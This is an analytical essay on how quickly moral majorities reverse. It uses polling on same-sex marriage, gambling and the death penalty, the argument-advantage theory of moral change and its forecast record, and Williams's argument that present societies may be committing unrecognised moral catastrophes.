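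Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. It rose faster than support for interracial marriage in percentage points (1.7 a year compared with 1.4), but more slowly in log odds (0.07 a year compared with 0.09). The rise was uneven. Support reached 42% in 2004, fell to 37% in 2005 and was 40% in 2009. It first passed half in May 2011, at 53%, but that December Gallup found 48% in favour and 48% against. Support was 60% in May 2015, the month before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, and 58% in July.

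Some of the early figures depend on what Gallup asked beforehand. In 2004, support was 42% in the one poll where Gallup asked other questions about gay rights and relations before the marriage question. It was between 32% and 36% in the four polls that year without those earlier questions (Gallup, 2026).

Support has fallen every year since 2023 and is now 65%. Most of the decline is among Republicans. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that their support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while independents' support fell six points to 67% and Democrats' stayed at 87%. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes over the same period, which may partly explain the decline.

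Same-sex marriage doesn't strictly count as an overturned consensus. Opposition was 68% in 1996, just short of the 70% threshold, and the new majority was above the threshold for only three polls before it fell back. Interracial marriage is a better example for anyone arguing that a consensus is easily overturned.

### Trends that turned in 2026

In the year to May 2026, the share of Americans calling birth control morally acceptable fell from 90% to 83%. Acceptance of gambling fell from 63% to 57%, and acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% to 58%. Majorities still accepted all three, but anyone who had extended the trends of the previous twenty years would have predicted the wrong direction.

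Each year's poll has a margin of error of about five points, so the margin on the change between two years is about seven (5 × √2, because the polls are independent). The nine-point fall for births outside marriage exceeds that, so it is unlikely to be chance. The fall for birth control also exceeds its margin, which is closer to five points because figures near 90% vary less from sample to sample. Gallup counts the six-point fall for gambling as significant too, but it looks borderline.

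The same 1,001 people answered every item, so if the sample happened to be unusually traditional, several figures would have dropped together. Some of the changes within parties are also odd enough to suggest noise. Independents' acceptance of divorce fell by 14 points in a year while Republicans' rose by 12, though this could also mean that different people were calling themselves independents.

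The one-year fall in moral acceptance of gambling is the least certain of these falls, but it has the most support from other data. In separate polls of more than 2,200 adults that summer, Gallup found that 45% had gambled in the past year, down from 64% a decade earlier, though people can stop gambling without deciding that it's wrong. Moral acceptance had also dropped before the one-year fall, from 71% in 2022.

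On births outside marriage, the share who think it very important that a couple with a child marry rose from 29% in 2020 to 39% in 2026. But Gallup asked that question in the same May poll, so an unusual sample would have affected both answers. On birth control, there is only one low reading. The Independent reports that Megan Brenan, an editor at Gallup, left open whether the results were a swing of the pendulum or "a real beginning of something".

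Other views have hardly moved. In both 2001 and 2026, 89% of Americans said that extramarital affairs were wrong, and the figure stayed between 85% and 93% in every poll between those years. Opposition to human cloning stayed between 81% and 90%. Acceptance of sex between unmarried people, by contrast, rose from 53% to 76% and then fell to 65%. In both 1986 and 2012, the research organisation NORC found that 66% of Americans thought sex between 14- to 16-year-olds was always wrong. Greater tolerance about sex in general didn't weaken every sexual norm, so a single rate of change for "sexual morality" would describe these views poorly.

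### Replacement and persuasion

A majority can change sides without anyone changing their mind, if older people with one view die and younger people with another replace them. In 2019, The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* compared this process with individual changes of mind, using the General Social Survey, which the University of Chicago has run since 1972.

Opinion on banning communist books from public libraries changed almost entirely because younger generations replaced older ones. In 1972, 42% of Americans favoured a ban. Support was 55% among those born before 1928 and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. The older group made up 49% of respondents, so it accounted for about 27 of the 42 percentage points. By 2019 that group was no longer in the sample, and millennials, who strongly oppose a ban, made up 36% of it. Support had fallen to about a quarter,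 although views within each generation had barely changed.

Support for same-sex marriage, by contrast, grew mostly because people changed their minds. From 2004, it rose from 20% to 49% among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 45% to 78% among those born after 1980. The replacement of older generations by younger ones also added to the national total. On six of the eight questions The Economist examined, replacement accounted for more of the change than people changing their minds did, and on average its effect was about twice as large. Marijuana was the only other exception.

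How quickly a consensus can fall depends on whether opinion changes through generational replacement or persuasion. Replacement takes decades, and observers can anticipate it from the gap between young and old. Persuasion can be much faster and can reverse. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell 18 points in four years, far too quickly for replacement to explain, though some of the fall may come from supporters leaving the party.

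A gap between young and old doesn't prove that opinion will shift as younger generations replace older ones, however, because people may change their views as they age. Age and survey year together determine birth year, so a single survey can't show whether 20-year-olds differ from their elders because of their generation or because of their age. Even with many surveys, analysts need some assumption to separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year.

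In *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, Rainey and Jackson (2026) studied support for legal abortion using 33 rounds of the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2022. They scored respondents from 0 to 6 by how many situations they thought abortion should be legal in, such as after a rape or when a family couldn't afford another child. Their statistical model let the effect of age vary by survey year and by generation. Support varied a lot between survey years and declined from about the age of 40, but it differed little between generations.

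If that is right, commentators who expect Generation Z to keep its present views on abortion into old age are probably mistaken. The model groups birth years into five broad generations, which helps to separate the effects of generation and age but makes the result depend somewhat on where the generations are divided. The Economist's comparison has a related weakness, because a generation's views could look constant if ageing pushed them one way while events pushed them the other.

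Populations also change in ways other than age. Gallup attributes part of the growing acceptance of polygamy to the falling share of married adults, who accept it less. But that share fell by only four percentage points, from 53% to 49%, and acceptance differed between married and unmarried people by at most ten points. Multiplying the two gives an effect of less than half a point, so nearly all of the rise must have other causes.

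### What people think has changed

Few people know these polling figures, so their sense of how fast morals change comes from memory, conversation and the news. In 2022 the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana tested how accurate that sense is. They showed people real polling questions on 51 issues and asked what percentage of Americans had given a particular answer in two years, usually decades apart. For example, people estimated how many Americans agreed in 1986 and in 2018 that a child sometimes needs "a good, hard spanking". Mastroianni and Dana concluded that people had little idea how attitudes had changed.

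In *The accuracy of gist*, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) reanalysed the answers of Mastroianni and Dana's 1,445 participants, along with two earlier datasets of their own. They judged people's perceptions of opinion change much more favourably than Mastroianni and Dana had. Across issues, the correlation between the average perceived change and the real change was 0.71 in Mastroianni and Dana's data and almost the same in the other two datasets. Among people who thought opinion on an issue had changed, 70% got the direction right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

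The two conclusions are compatible, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. Someone who thought every change was three times its actual size would still have a correlation of 1. Vartanova and colleagues also report that 99% of Mastroianni and Dana's participants tended to see more change where there had been more, but someone who noticed only a tenth of each change would do so too. People also underestimated the fastest shifts, including the one on gay marriage.

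The public is therefore reasonably good at judging which American attitudes have risen or fallen, but poor at judging by how much. We need the size of the change to calculate how often majorities reverse, because a view with 90% support loses its majority if support falls to 45% but not if it falls to 75%. All three datasets come from the United States, and it's unclear whether people in countries with a less free press would judge these changes as well.

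### Wording, pollsters and hidden opinions

Whether a poll shows a consensus can depend on the answers it offers. Pew Research Center allowed Americans to say that gambling is "not a moral issue", and 50% chose that answer while only 20% called gambling morally acceptable, according to Good Faith Media's *North Americans More Accepting of Gambling Than Global Peers* (2026). Together, the two groups make up 70%, a consensus that gambling isn't wrong. Gallup doesn't offer the "not a moral issue" option, and it found that 63% called gambling acceptable in 2025 and 57% in 2026, too few for a consensus.

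Asking about the law instead of morality also changes the answers. Moore reports that in 2003, 60% of Americans said homosexual relations should be legal, but only 44% called homosexual behaviour morally acceptable. In the same poll, 74% favoured the death penalty for murder and 64% called it morally acceptable. A count of policy views would therefore have started with a consensus for the death penalty, unlike the count of moral views above.

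Pollsters also disagree with each other. Pew Research Center's *Support for the death penalty is up from 2021* (2026) put support at 66% in July 2026. Gallup found 49% three months later, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Pew offers four answers, from strongly favour to strongly oppose, and Gallup offers two, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap of seventeen points. Comparing a Gallup poll from one decade with a Pew poll from another could easily suggest a reversal that never happened or hide a real one.

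Even a single pollster's methods change. Gallup adjusted its 2026 sample to match the country's party identification, which it had not done in 2023. If the earlier sample had too many Democrats or Republicans, part of any difference between the two years comes from the adjustment.

The death penalty series, which goes back to 1936, also shows how much a conclusion can depend on when the record starts. Support was 59% in the first poll and had fallen to 42% by 1966, when 47% were opposed. It then rose to 80% in 1994, according to Gallup, and is now 49%. A researcher with only the polls from 1966 to 1994 would have seen a consensus form, and one with only the later polls would have seen support fall below half. Most other moral questions have a much shorter record, so analysts often can't tell whether a change will last or is half of a cycle.

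Respondents may also misrepresent their views because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). This can make public opinion change suddenly. In a group of ten people who all privately reject a norm, one might object even if nobody else does, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. The first objection then sets off all the others, and the norm collapses. But in a group where the second person waits for two others to object, only the first does. Both groups hold the same private opinions, but if people didn't trust a pollster to keep their answers secret, the poll would find 100% opposition in the first group and 10% in the second.

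It's difficult to know how much of a reversal in the polls is a change in opinion and how much is a change in what people will admit. Some white Americans in 1958 may have concealed their approval of interracial marriage, and some people in 2021 may have concealed their disapproval. If so, opinion changed less than the rise from 4% to 94% suggests, though it's hard to imagine that concealment accounts for most of the rise.

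People can misjudge a norm even when they would all answer a confidential survey honestly. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others agreed. An observer who relied on the men's beliefs about one another would have missed a consensus well above the 70% line. The mistake also affected the men's behavior. When the researchers told a randomly chosen half of them the true figure, 32% of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

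## How fast moral opinion moves and how well the change can be predicted

Estimating how fast each view gains or loses support uses more of the survey data than counting reversals does. In a count of reversals, a view that falls from 90% support to 55% counts the same as one that never moves, although the first could lose its majority within a few years. Researchers can also use the speed to estimate roughly when a consensus would lose its majority.

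### Rates of change on 33 issues

*Global directions of change in moral norms* provides the widest set of estimates. Strimling and colleagues combined two programmes of repeated national surveys, the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and the International Social Survey Programme. Both have asked representative samples some of the same questions every few years since the 1980s. The researchers included all 33 questions about right and wrong that had appeared in at least two rounds, so they could not select for famous reversals.

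For each question, they estimated one average rate of change, in log odds per decade, while letting every society start from its own level. On ten-point scales, they counted answers of 7 to 10 as acceptance and 1 to 4 as rejection, and dropped 5 and 6, so a "majority" here means a majority of people who took a side.

Acceptance of homosexuality rose fastest, by about 0.65 log-odds per decade, so the odds of acceptance nearly doubled every ten years (e^0.65 ≈ 1.9). Other views barely changed, and some that were already strict became stricter. The last two columns of the table show how long a consensus would take to fall to 50% at the measured rate.

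| View | Societies | Change in log odds per decade | Years from 80% to 50% | Years from 90% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can't be justified | 92 | −0.65 | 21 | 34 |
| Taking soft drugs can't be justified | 45 | −0.53 | 26 | 41 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | 42 | −0.38 | 36 | 58 |
| Divorce can't be justified | 93 | −0.36 | 39 | 61 |
| Suicide can't be justified | 93 | −0.23 | 60 | 96 |
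| Killing in self-defence can be justified | 16 | 0.00 | No fall | No fall |
| Lying can't be justified | 38 | +0.07 | No fall | No fall |
| Adultery can't be justified | 37 | +0.25 | No fall | No fall |

The calculation behind the last two columns is short. If a share p of people hold a view, and the view loses r in log odds per decade, then

years to 50% = 10 × ln(p / (1 − p)) / r

For an 80% majority, ln(0.8 / 0.2) is 1.39. Dividing by 0.65 and multiplying by 10 gives 21 years.

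These times assume a constant rate, but real rates vary. In 1973, 81% of Americans who gave an opinion said that sex between two adults of the same sex was always or almost always wrong, according to the counts on the General Social Survey's *homosex* page. The figure was 82% in 1987 and just under 50% by 2010. With a rate of 0.65, the formula predicts that the majority would last 24 years from 1987, and it lasted 23. The formula predicts 22 years from 1973, but the majority lasted 37. Someone who had measured the trend between 1973 and 1987 would have expected no fall.

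The rates of change are somewhat stable over time. On the 25 questions with enough survey rounds to compare an earlier period with a later one, the rates in the two periods had a correlation of 0.66. Strimling and colleagues also split the societies randomly into two halves 300 times, and the correlation between the average changes in each half was never below 0.57. Societies therefore tend to move in similar directions on the same issues, although a global average can be a poor guide to any one country.

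### Moral argument theory

Strimling and colleagues explain the differences in speed by the kinds of argument people can give for each side. They distinguish individualising arguments, which concern what happens to individuals (harm, fairness and liberty), from binding arguments, which concern the group and its order (loyalty, authority and purity). "We should not be cruel" is an individualising argument, and "we should conform to the traditions of society" is a binding one.

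Their theory divides people into two types. Moral liberals respond only to individualising arguments, while moral conservatives respond equally to both kinds. The labels describe which arguments can change a person's mind, not how the person votes. The researchers accept that the division is too simple, because liberals sometimes treat things as sacred too.

The theory's main quantity is argument advantage, which is how much better appeals to harm, fairness and liberty can justify one side of an issue than the other. To measure it, the researchers recruited 965 people online in the United States and Greece. Participants answered yes or no to a question, such as whether divorce can be justified. They then rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each of several stock arguments could support their own answer and how well it could support the opposite one. An answer's argument advantage is the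 average rating of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for it minus their average rating for the opposite answer.

Accepting homosexuality had an argument advantage of 0.57, accepting divorce 0.44, accepting abortion 0.20 and accepting lying 0.01. Accepting parents beating their children had an advantage of −0.28, so the advantage lay with opposing it. Ratings barely differed between Americans and Greeks, men and women, or younger and older participants. But argument advantage only measures which kinds of reason people can offer for a view, not whether those reasons are good.

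An example shows why the theory predicts drift in one direction. Suppose a town has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, both groups are evenly split on some question, and everyone hears one argument from a random neighbour. About 250 liberals on the disadvantaged side will hear an argument for the advantaged side. If it persuades 10% of them, 25 will switch. Another 250 liberals on the advantaged side will hear an argument for the disadvantaged side, but if the argument advantage is 0.6, it will persuade only 4% of them, so 10 will switch. The advantaged view gains 15 liberals. Among conservatives, 25 people switch each way, so their split doesn't change at first. But slightly more than half the town now holds the advantaged view, so conservatives will hear it more often in the next round and start to move towards it too.

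In the general version, q is the share of liberals in the population. The shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged view are l and c, and its share in the whole population is p. In each step a person hears an argument with probability d. A relevant argument for the opposite view persuades with probability s, except that liberals leave the advantaged view with the lower probability (1 − a)s, where a is the argument advantage. The changes in one step are then

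change in l = ds[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]

change in c = dsq(l − c)

Multiplying the first by q and the second by 1 − q, then adding them, gives the change in the whole population:

change in p = dsqa × l(1 − p)

No term on the right side of the equation can be negative, so total support for the advantaged view never falls. When liberals and conservatives hold similar views, l is close to p, and support follows an S-shaped curve whose log odds rise at a nearly constant rate. This partly justifies the constant rate used in the time calculation above. The rate increases with the argument advantage and the share of liberals.

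Under the model, as long as a few liberals dissent, any consensus on the disadvantaged side will eventually reverse, while a consensus on the advantaged side will last forever. The size of the majority would affect only how long a reversal takes.

Some direct evidence supports the theory's assumptions. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. The results supported the hypothesis that individualising arguments can sway everyone, while binding arguments can sway conservatives. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024) tested the theory's prediction that liberals move first and conservatives follow along a similar curve, so that the gap between them widens and then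 narrows. Data on 55 issues in the General Social Survey generally fitted this pattern.

### How well the theory fits global change

Strimling and colleagues specified their main test in advance. The correlation between argument advantage and the rate of change was 0.87 on 10 issues in 50 societies from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. It was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.83) on 15 issues in 14 societies from the International Social Survey Programme. Across all 33 issues and 94 societies it was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the variation. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.79 across 35 policies.

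The theory was most clearly wrong about immigrants. Giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens had an argument advantage of 0.47, one of the largest in the study, yet support for it fell by 0.24 per decade across 25 countries. The researchers suggest that this happened because the number of migrants grew and people worried about the economic and social effects, which the theory leaves out. That's plausible, but one could explain away almost any wrong prediction by pointing to a similar change in circumstances.

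The published estimates include other misses. On 16 questions one side had an advantage of at least 0.3, and opinion moved towards that side on 13 of them, away from it on two, and not at all on one. On the 17 questions with smaller advantages, opinion moved as predicted on six and the wrong way on nine, though five of those nine changes were under 0.1. One of the larger wrong-way changes was in acceptance of beating children, which rose by 0.14 per decade. The theory is therefore fairly reliable on issues where one side has a large advantage, and not much use on others.

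The 33 questions also overlap. Homosexuality, premarital sex and extramarital sex each appear twice, and abortion appears three times, so they cover fewer than 30 separate subjects, many of them about sex and family.

It is also hard to tell from the data which arguments are responsible for the change. The researchers also measured which side had the advantage in appeals to loyalty, authority and purity, and opinion tended to move away from that side. The correlation was −0.65, about as strong as the one with individualising arguments. They take this as support for their theory, but the same pattern could appear if appeals to God and tradition were losing their force for unrelated reasons, such as a decline in religious belief. The difference matters for prediction because, in that case, a religious revival could reverse the trend.

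The theory does better than this rival on one point. It predicts faster change in societies with more moral liberals, and the researchers found this pattern across 48 societies, using questionnaires about which moral concerns people consider relevant, but the effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

The participants also rated the arguments after most of the change had happened. Once acceptance of homosexuality is widespread, people may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for it. Older and younger participants gave similar ratings, which is some reassurance, but they all gave them in the same decade. A better test is to use the ratings to forecast a survey's results before seeing them.

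### Forecasts of American opinion

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) uses the General Social Survey to compare three forecasting methods. The no-change method predicts that support will stay where it was in the latest survey. The trend method fits a line to an issue's past support, in log odds, and extends it. The argument method estimates from many issues at once how much drift usually goes with a given argument advantage, then applies that drift to each issue, so it can forecast opinion on an issue that pollsters have asked about only once.

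The team first tested the methods on old data, using the survey's results up to 2010, 2012, 2014 or 2016 to forecast support for 63 moral opinions in 2018. They scored each method by its mean squared error, with errors measured in percentage points. For example, a forecast of 60% has a squared error of 25 if the result was 65%.

| Forecast | Argument method | Trend method | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
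| 2010 to 2018 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2014 to 2018 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 2018 to 2021 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| 2018 to 2021, without 14 items | 15.7 | 18.3 | 21.3 |

Over eight years, the argument method had less than half the squared error of the no-change method. The gain looks smaller after taking square roots, which gives typical errors of 4.5 points for the argument method, 5.3 for trends and 6.7 for no change. These weren't true forecasts, because the argument ratings date from years after 2010.

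Before the next survey's results came out, the team registered a forecast for 102 issues and said the method would succeed if its squared error was lower than that of a no-change forecast. The pandemic delayed the survey from 2020 to 2021, so they extended the predicted changes by a year. The survey covered 60 of the 102 issues. The squared error was 29.7 for both the argument method and trends, and 32.7 for no change. The forecast met the team's criterion, but the improvement was very small, with a typical error of 5.4 points against 5.7 for no change.

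The argument method did better on direction. It was right on 68% of the issues, compared with 60% for trends and 50% for guessing.

The forecast used opinion data only up to 2018, so it didn't account for the nationwide protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 or the mob attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which happened while the new survey was under way. The argument method predicted more tolerance for speeches by people who want the military to run the country, but tolerance fell, an error of nearly 13 points. The team then removed 14 items on race, police violence and speech by racists or militarists. The method predicted the direction of change correctly on 76% of the remaining issues, which, compared with its accuracy on all the issues, implies that it was right on only about six of the 14 removed items. Its error was also clearly lower than that of trends once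 those items were gone. But the team chose which items to remove after seeing the results, so the improved scores deserve less weight. Someone who wants to know whether a consensus will last also can't exclude in advance the issues that unexpected events will affect.

The survey had also changed. Interviewers had previously visited people at home, but in 2021 most respondents filled in a web questionnaire, and the response rate dropped from 60% to 17%. Opinion on spanking children appeared to move almost 12 points in three years without any comparable event. Part of that shift was probably due to a difference in who answered, and the same could be true of other items.

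### The forecasts to 2030 and the American pullback

The team also published forecasts for every second year up to 2030, and expected the argument method's advantage over trends to become detectable from 2022. The forecasts can now be checked, because the survey ran again in 2022 and 2024, and NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) announced the release of the 2024 results. But nobody seems to have published how well the forecasts did in either year. A policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where the theory's main authors work, recommends the method to government agencies and marketers but reports only the 2021 test.

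On some issues, later results seem to count against the theory. The share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" was 57% in 2018, 62% in 2021, 61% in 2022 and about 55% in 2024. If it had risen from 2018 at the global rate of 0.65 per decade, it would have reached 66% by 2024. Support for traditional gender roles declined from the 1970s to the 2000s but rose in several surveys between about 2021 and 2024, according to Good Authority's *Young Republicans are becoming more conservative*. Gallup found that moral acceptance of changing one's gender fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026.

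Tests of bias show a similar pattern. The anti-gay bias that people show in quick word-sorting tasks fell by 64% from 2007 to 2020. Charlesworth, a psychologist then at Harvard, used the earlier part of this trend to forecast that the bias would reach zero between 2025 and 2045. New data on 2.5 million Americans, in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024*, show bias rising again. On sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone, openly reported bias rose by 10% to 108%, and bias in the sorting tasks rose by 6% to 13%. The larger percentages are partly due to low starting levels. Reported racial bias, for example, was close to zero in 2020.

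Bias had previously fallen most among younger respondents, but it now rose more among them than among older ones. If that lasted, opinion would no longer move in the same direction as before when younger generations replaced older ones. But the Survey Center on American Life (2026) cites polling in which men born in the 2000s hold much the same views on abortion and same-sex marriage as men born in the 1980s, and are much more liberal than older men.

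In 2019 the Institute for Futures Studies' *74 predictions on moral and political development* described opinion on abortion as virtually unchanged. Support for legal abortion for any reason then rose from 50% in the 2018 General Social Survey to 60% in 2024. The argument method predicts a rise, but a slower one. The US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion may have sped up the change.

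The theory is compatible with a few bad years, because it always allowed for sudden events to outweigh arguments in the short run. The fall in support for same-sex relations from 62% to 55% amounts to 0.29 in log odds, or about four and a half years of drift at the global rate. If the drift resumed in 2024, support would be back at 62% by about 2029. Part of the fall may also be an artefact of the unusual 2021 survey. But if support were still around 55% in the mid-2030s, it would be hard to keep calling the fall temporary.

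Support for the advantaged view can't fall in the model, so a longer decline would need a cause outside it. For example, political leaders could campaign against the view, or its opponents could find better arguments from fairness or harm, which would change the argument advantage. The researchers treat argument advantages as fixed, but they admit this can only be approximately true.

Attitudes to sexuality, gender roles and transgender people also changed direction at roughly the same time, so a forecaster who was wrong about one was probably wrong about the others.

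### Expecting the future to agree

Most people guess whether a moral view will last without using argument ratings or trend lines, and their guesses depend on what they would like to happen. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans for their own views on nine topics and their predictions of public opinion. Among those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% predicted that more Americans would favour easier access in 20 years. Among those who wanted it to be harder, only 47% did. The researchers found the same tendency on same-sex marriage, climate change, and even Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

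People expect others to come to share their views, which is different from overestimating how many already do. In a second study, supporters and opponents of Donald Trump each expected opinion to move their way. Supporters thought that 49% of the other participants supported him now and that 57% would a year later, while opponents guessed 37% now and 29% a year later. Participants' preferences still affected their answers in another version of the forecast, where they had money at stake.

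In a third study, most people across Britain, China, Japan and the Netherlands combined expected a majority of their compatriots to share their political ideology in 20 years, though the effect was not statistically significant in the Netherlands. The bias also grows when people regard their view as objectively correct. Rogers and colleagues asked some participants to write why a sensible person would choose their preferred phone system, and others to write why a sensible person would choose the rival one. In the first group, 85% expected their own preference to be more popular in five years, compared with 70% in the second. People who are sure that a moral view is true may therefore be especially bad at judging how long it will remain popular.

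Because of this bias, people who share a present consensus will tend to think it permanent, and dissenters will tend to think it doomed. The bias is also a reason to be careful with moral argument theory, which will appeal to many liberals because it predicts that liberal positions will mostly gain. Scoring registered forecasts against a no-change forecast is a good safeguard, but unfortunately nobody seems to have scored the later ones.

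### Everyday norms

Nearly all of these rates concern disputed subjects. Manners give some idea of how norms change when hardly anyone campaigns about them. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations, such as singing in a library or flirting at a funeral. Ratings for 12 of the behaviours had also been collected between 2000 and 2003, so the researchers could compare 120 combinations of behaviour and situation across about twenty years. Their main comparison covered 22 societies.

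Norms became more permissive overall, but only by 0.03 points on a six-point scale, and people still disapproved of the same behaviors as their predecessors. Crying changed the most. Its acceptability rating rose by 0.56 points, with increases in all 22 societies. The rating for listening to music on headphones rose by 0.48, while flirting fell by 0.34 and arguing by 0.31.

The samples weren't representative, and more than half of the new participants were students. Two surveys also can't show what happened between them. But nobody chose the behaviours for being controversial, so the results suggest that the great majority of ordinary norms last more than twenty years. Etiquette may still be a poor guide to views about killing or property.

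Eriksson and colleagues were wrong in one of their predictions, that vulgar behaviour would become more acceptable as people cared less about purity. Norms for behaviours that people considered vulgar became stricter, although cursing became slightly more acceptable. The researchers suggest that people may have come to see vulgarity as harming those who take offence. That could be right, but if researchers can count the same behaviour as a matter of purity or of harm depending on the result, the distinction isn't much use for prediction.

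### Whether one base rate is enough

Suppose that, for each of the 33 measured trends, 80% of people held the view that is losing support, and that every trend continued at its measured global rate. Within 40 years, six of the 33 views (18%) would lose their majorities. The six concern homosexuality (which the surveys cover twice), soft drugs, divorce, gender roles and whether people who want children should marry. An 18% estimate for every consensus would therefore be much too low for views like these and much too high for the view that adultery is wrong.

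A single rate is more useful over short periods, because almost no consensus reverses quickly. Even between 2010 and 2018, when American opinion was changing fast, a typical moral opinion in the forecasting study moved by less than seven percentage points. A view with 80% support would have to fall 30 points to lose its majority. For nearly any consensus, a forecast that most people will still hold the view in ten years is very likely to be right, and argument ratings can hardly improve it.

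A 50-year forecast for a given issue should depend on the size of the majority, the recent direction of support, and whether the other side has a large argument advantage. If the other side has that advantage, a reversal is considerably more likely than average, though the American pullback is a reason not to give a date. With no history and no clear argument advantage, the average is about the best forecast available, and the uncertainty is very large. For example, the 96% of Americans who don't object to eating meat would lose their majority in 49 years if opinion moved as fast as it has on homosexuality, in 138 years if it moved as fast as it has on suicide, and never if it moved as it has on killing in self-defence.

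## Whether past reversals show that present moral views are mistaken

Forecasts of reversal don't show which present views are mistaken. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues more directly from history that Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it.

Williams calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious and large in scale, and if many members of the society bear some responsibility for it. The harm has to be closer to death or slavery than to insult, and he suggests a million victims a year as a guide to scale. He thinks, for example, that Americans who owned no slaves but bought what enslaved people had produced bore some responsibility for slavery.

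### The inductive argument

In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), John Danaher reduces Williams's first argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The present is probably like the past.
2. Most past societies took part in moral catastrophes without knowing it.
3. So present societies quite probably do too.

To support the second premise, Williams cites crusaders and inquisitors who killed and tortured for a God they called good. He can't believe that so many people only pretended to care about justice and honour, though he admits he is not a historian and is mostly giving his own impression. He also challenges readers to name a society, other than their own, that avoided oppressive discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture.

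Williams supports the first premise with the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, but still crucified people and kept slaves. Hundreds of generations have believed their values were right, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to be correct. Williams adds that the first people to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

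Williams's examples are famous horrors. Relying on well-remembered cases weakens his argument less than it would weaken an estimate of how often moral consensus reverses, because he claims only that nearly every society had at least one grave blind spot. A bigger problem is that societies inherited slavery and the subordination of women from their ancestors and neighbours, so hundreds of generations provide far fewer than hundreds of independent cases.

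The argument is also about how many societies have a blind spot, rather than how many views are wrong. A society has a blind spot if even one of its consensus views is gravely wrong. Suppose a society has 200 consensus views, each with an independent 2% chance of being gravely wrong. The chance that at least one is gravely wrong is 98% (1 − 0.98^200). Nearly every such society would have a blind spot, as Williams claims, although any given view would almost certainly be free of grave error.

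### The disjunctive argument

Williams's second argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that a catastrophe would probably still be under way even if all of a reader's favourite political causes had triumphed, because there are so many ways to go wrong. People could be mistaken about which beings matter morally, what harms them, how binding a promise is, which distributions are fair, how to punish, how much to help strangers, or what they owe to future generations.

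Present moral views could also be mistaken in opposite directions. Williams reasons that if fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans, slaughtering a hundred million of them a year could be comparably bad. If neither matters morally, American culture may be wrongly pressing about a million women a year to continue accidental pregnancies that greatly disrupt their plans.

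The calculation has three premises: at least 15 practices could be catastrophically wrong, we should be 95% confident that any given one isn't, and the 15 are independent. Our confidence that none of them is catastrophically wrong should then be 0.95^15, or 46%, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one is.

Williams chose the 5% chance of error as an illustration, and nobody measured it. If the chance were 1%, it would take 69 practices to make a catastrophe more likely than not. He considers his figures conservative because a full list would be much longer and the chance of error is higher for some practices. But his list includes abortion, imprisonment and taxation, on which many societies have no consensus. His argument is therefore a better reason to think that some policy is wrong than that some view with 70% support is wrong.

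The assumption that errors are independent affects the result even more than the 5% figure. Williams notes that some errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, and that this makes a catastrophe more likely, but the increase is tiny. Errors that tend to occur together lower the likelihood by much more. For example, a society that underestimates its duties to foreigners could be wrong about poverty, refugees and war all at once. The table's third row shows an extreme case, with a 10% chance that a society's moral judgement is so poor that each practice is as likely to be wrong as right, and a 90% chance that every practice is fine.

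| Assumption about the 15 practices | All acceptable | At least one catastrophe | Average number of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% each | 46% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Seven pairs of opposite errors and one single error, 5% each | 45% | 55% | 0.75 |
| One shared cause, 5% each | 90% | 10% | 0.75 |
| Independent, 1% each | 86% | 14% | 0.15 |

A shared cause makes it much less likely that any moral catastrophe is occurring, but the average number of catastrophes stays the same because, when they do occur, many occur together. The lower probability therefore offers little reassurance to someone worried about the total amount of wrongdoing.

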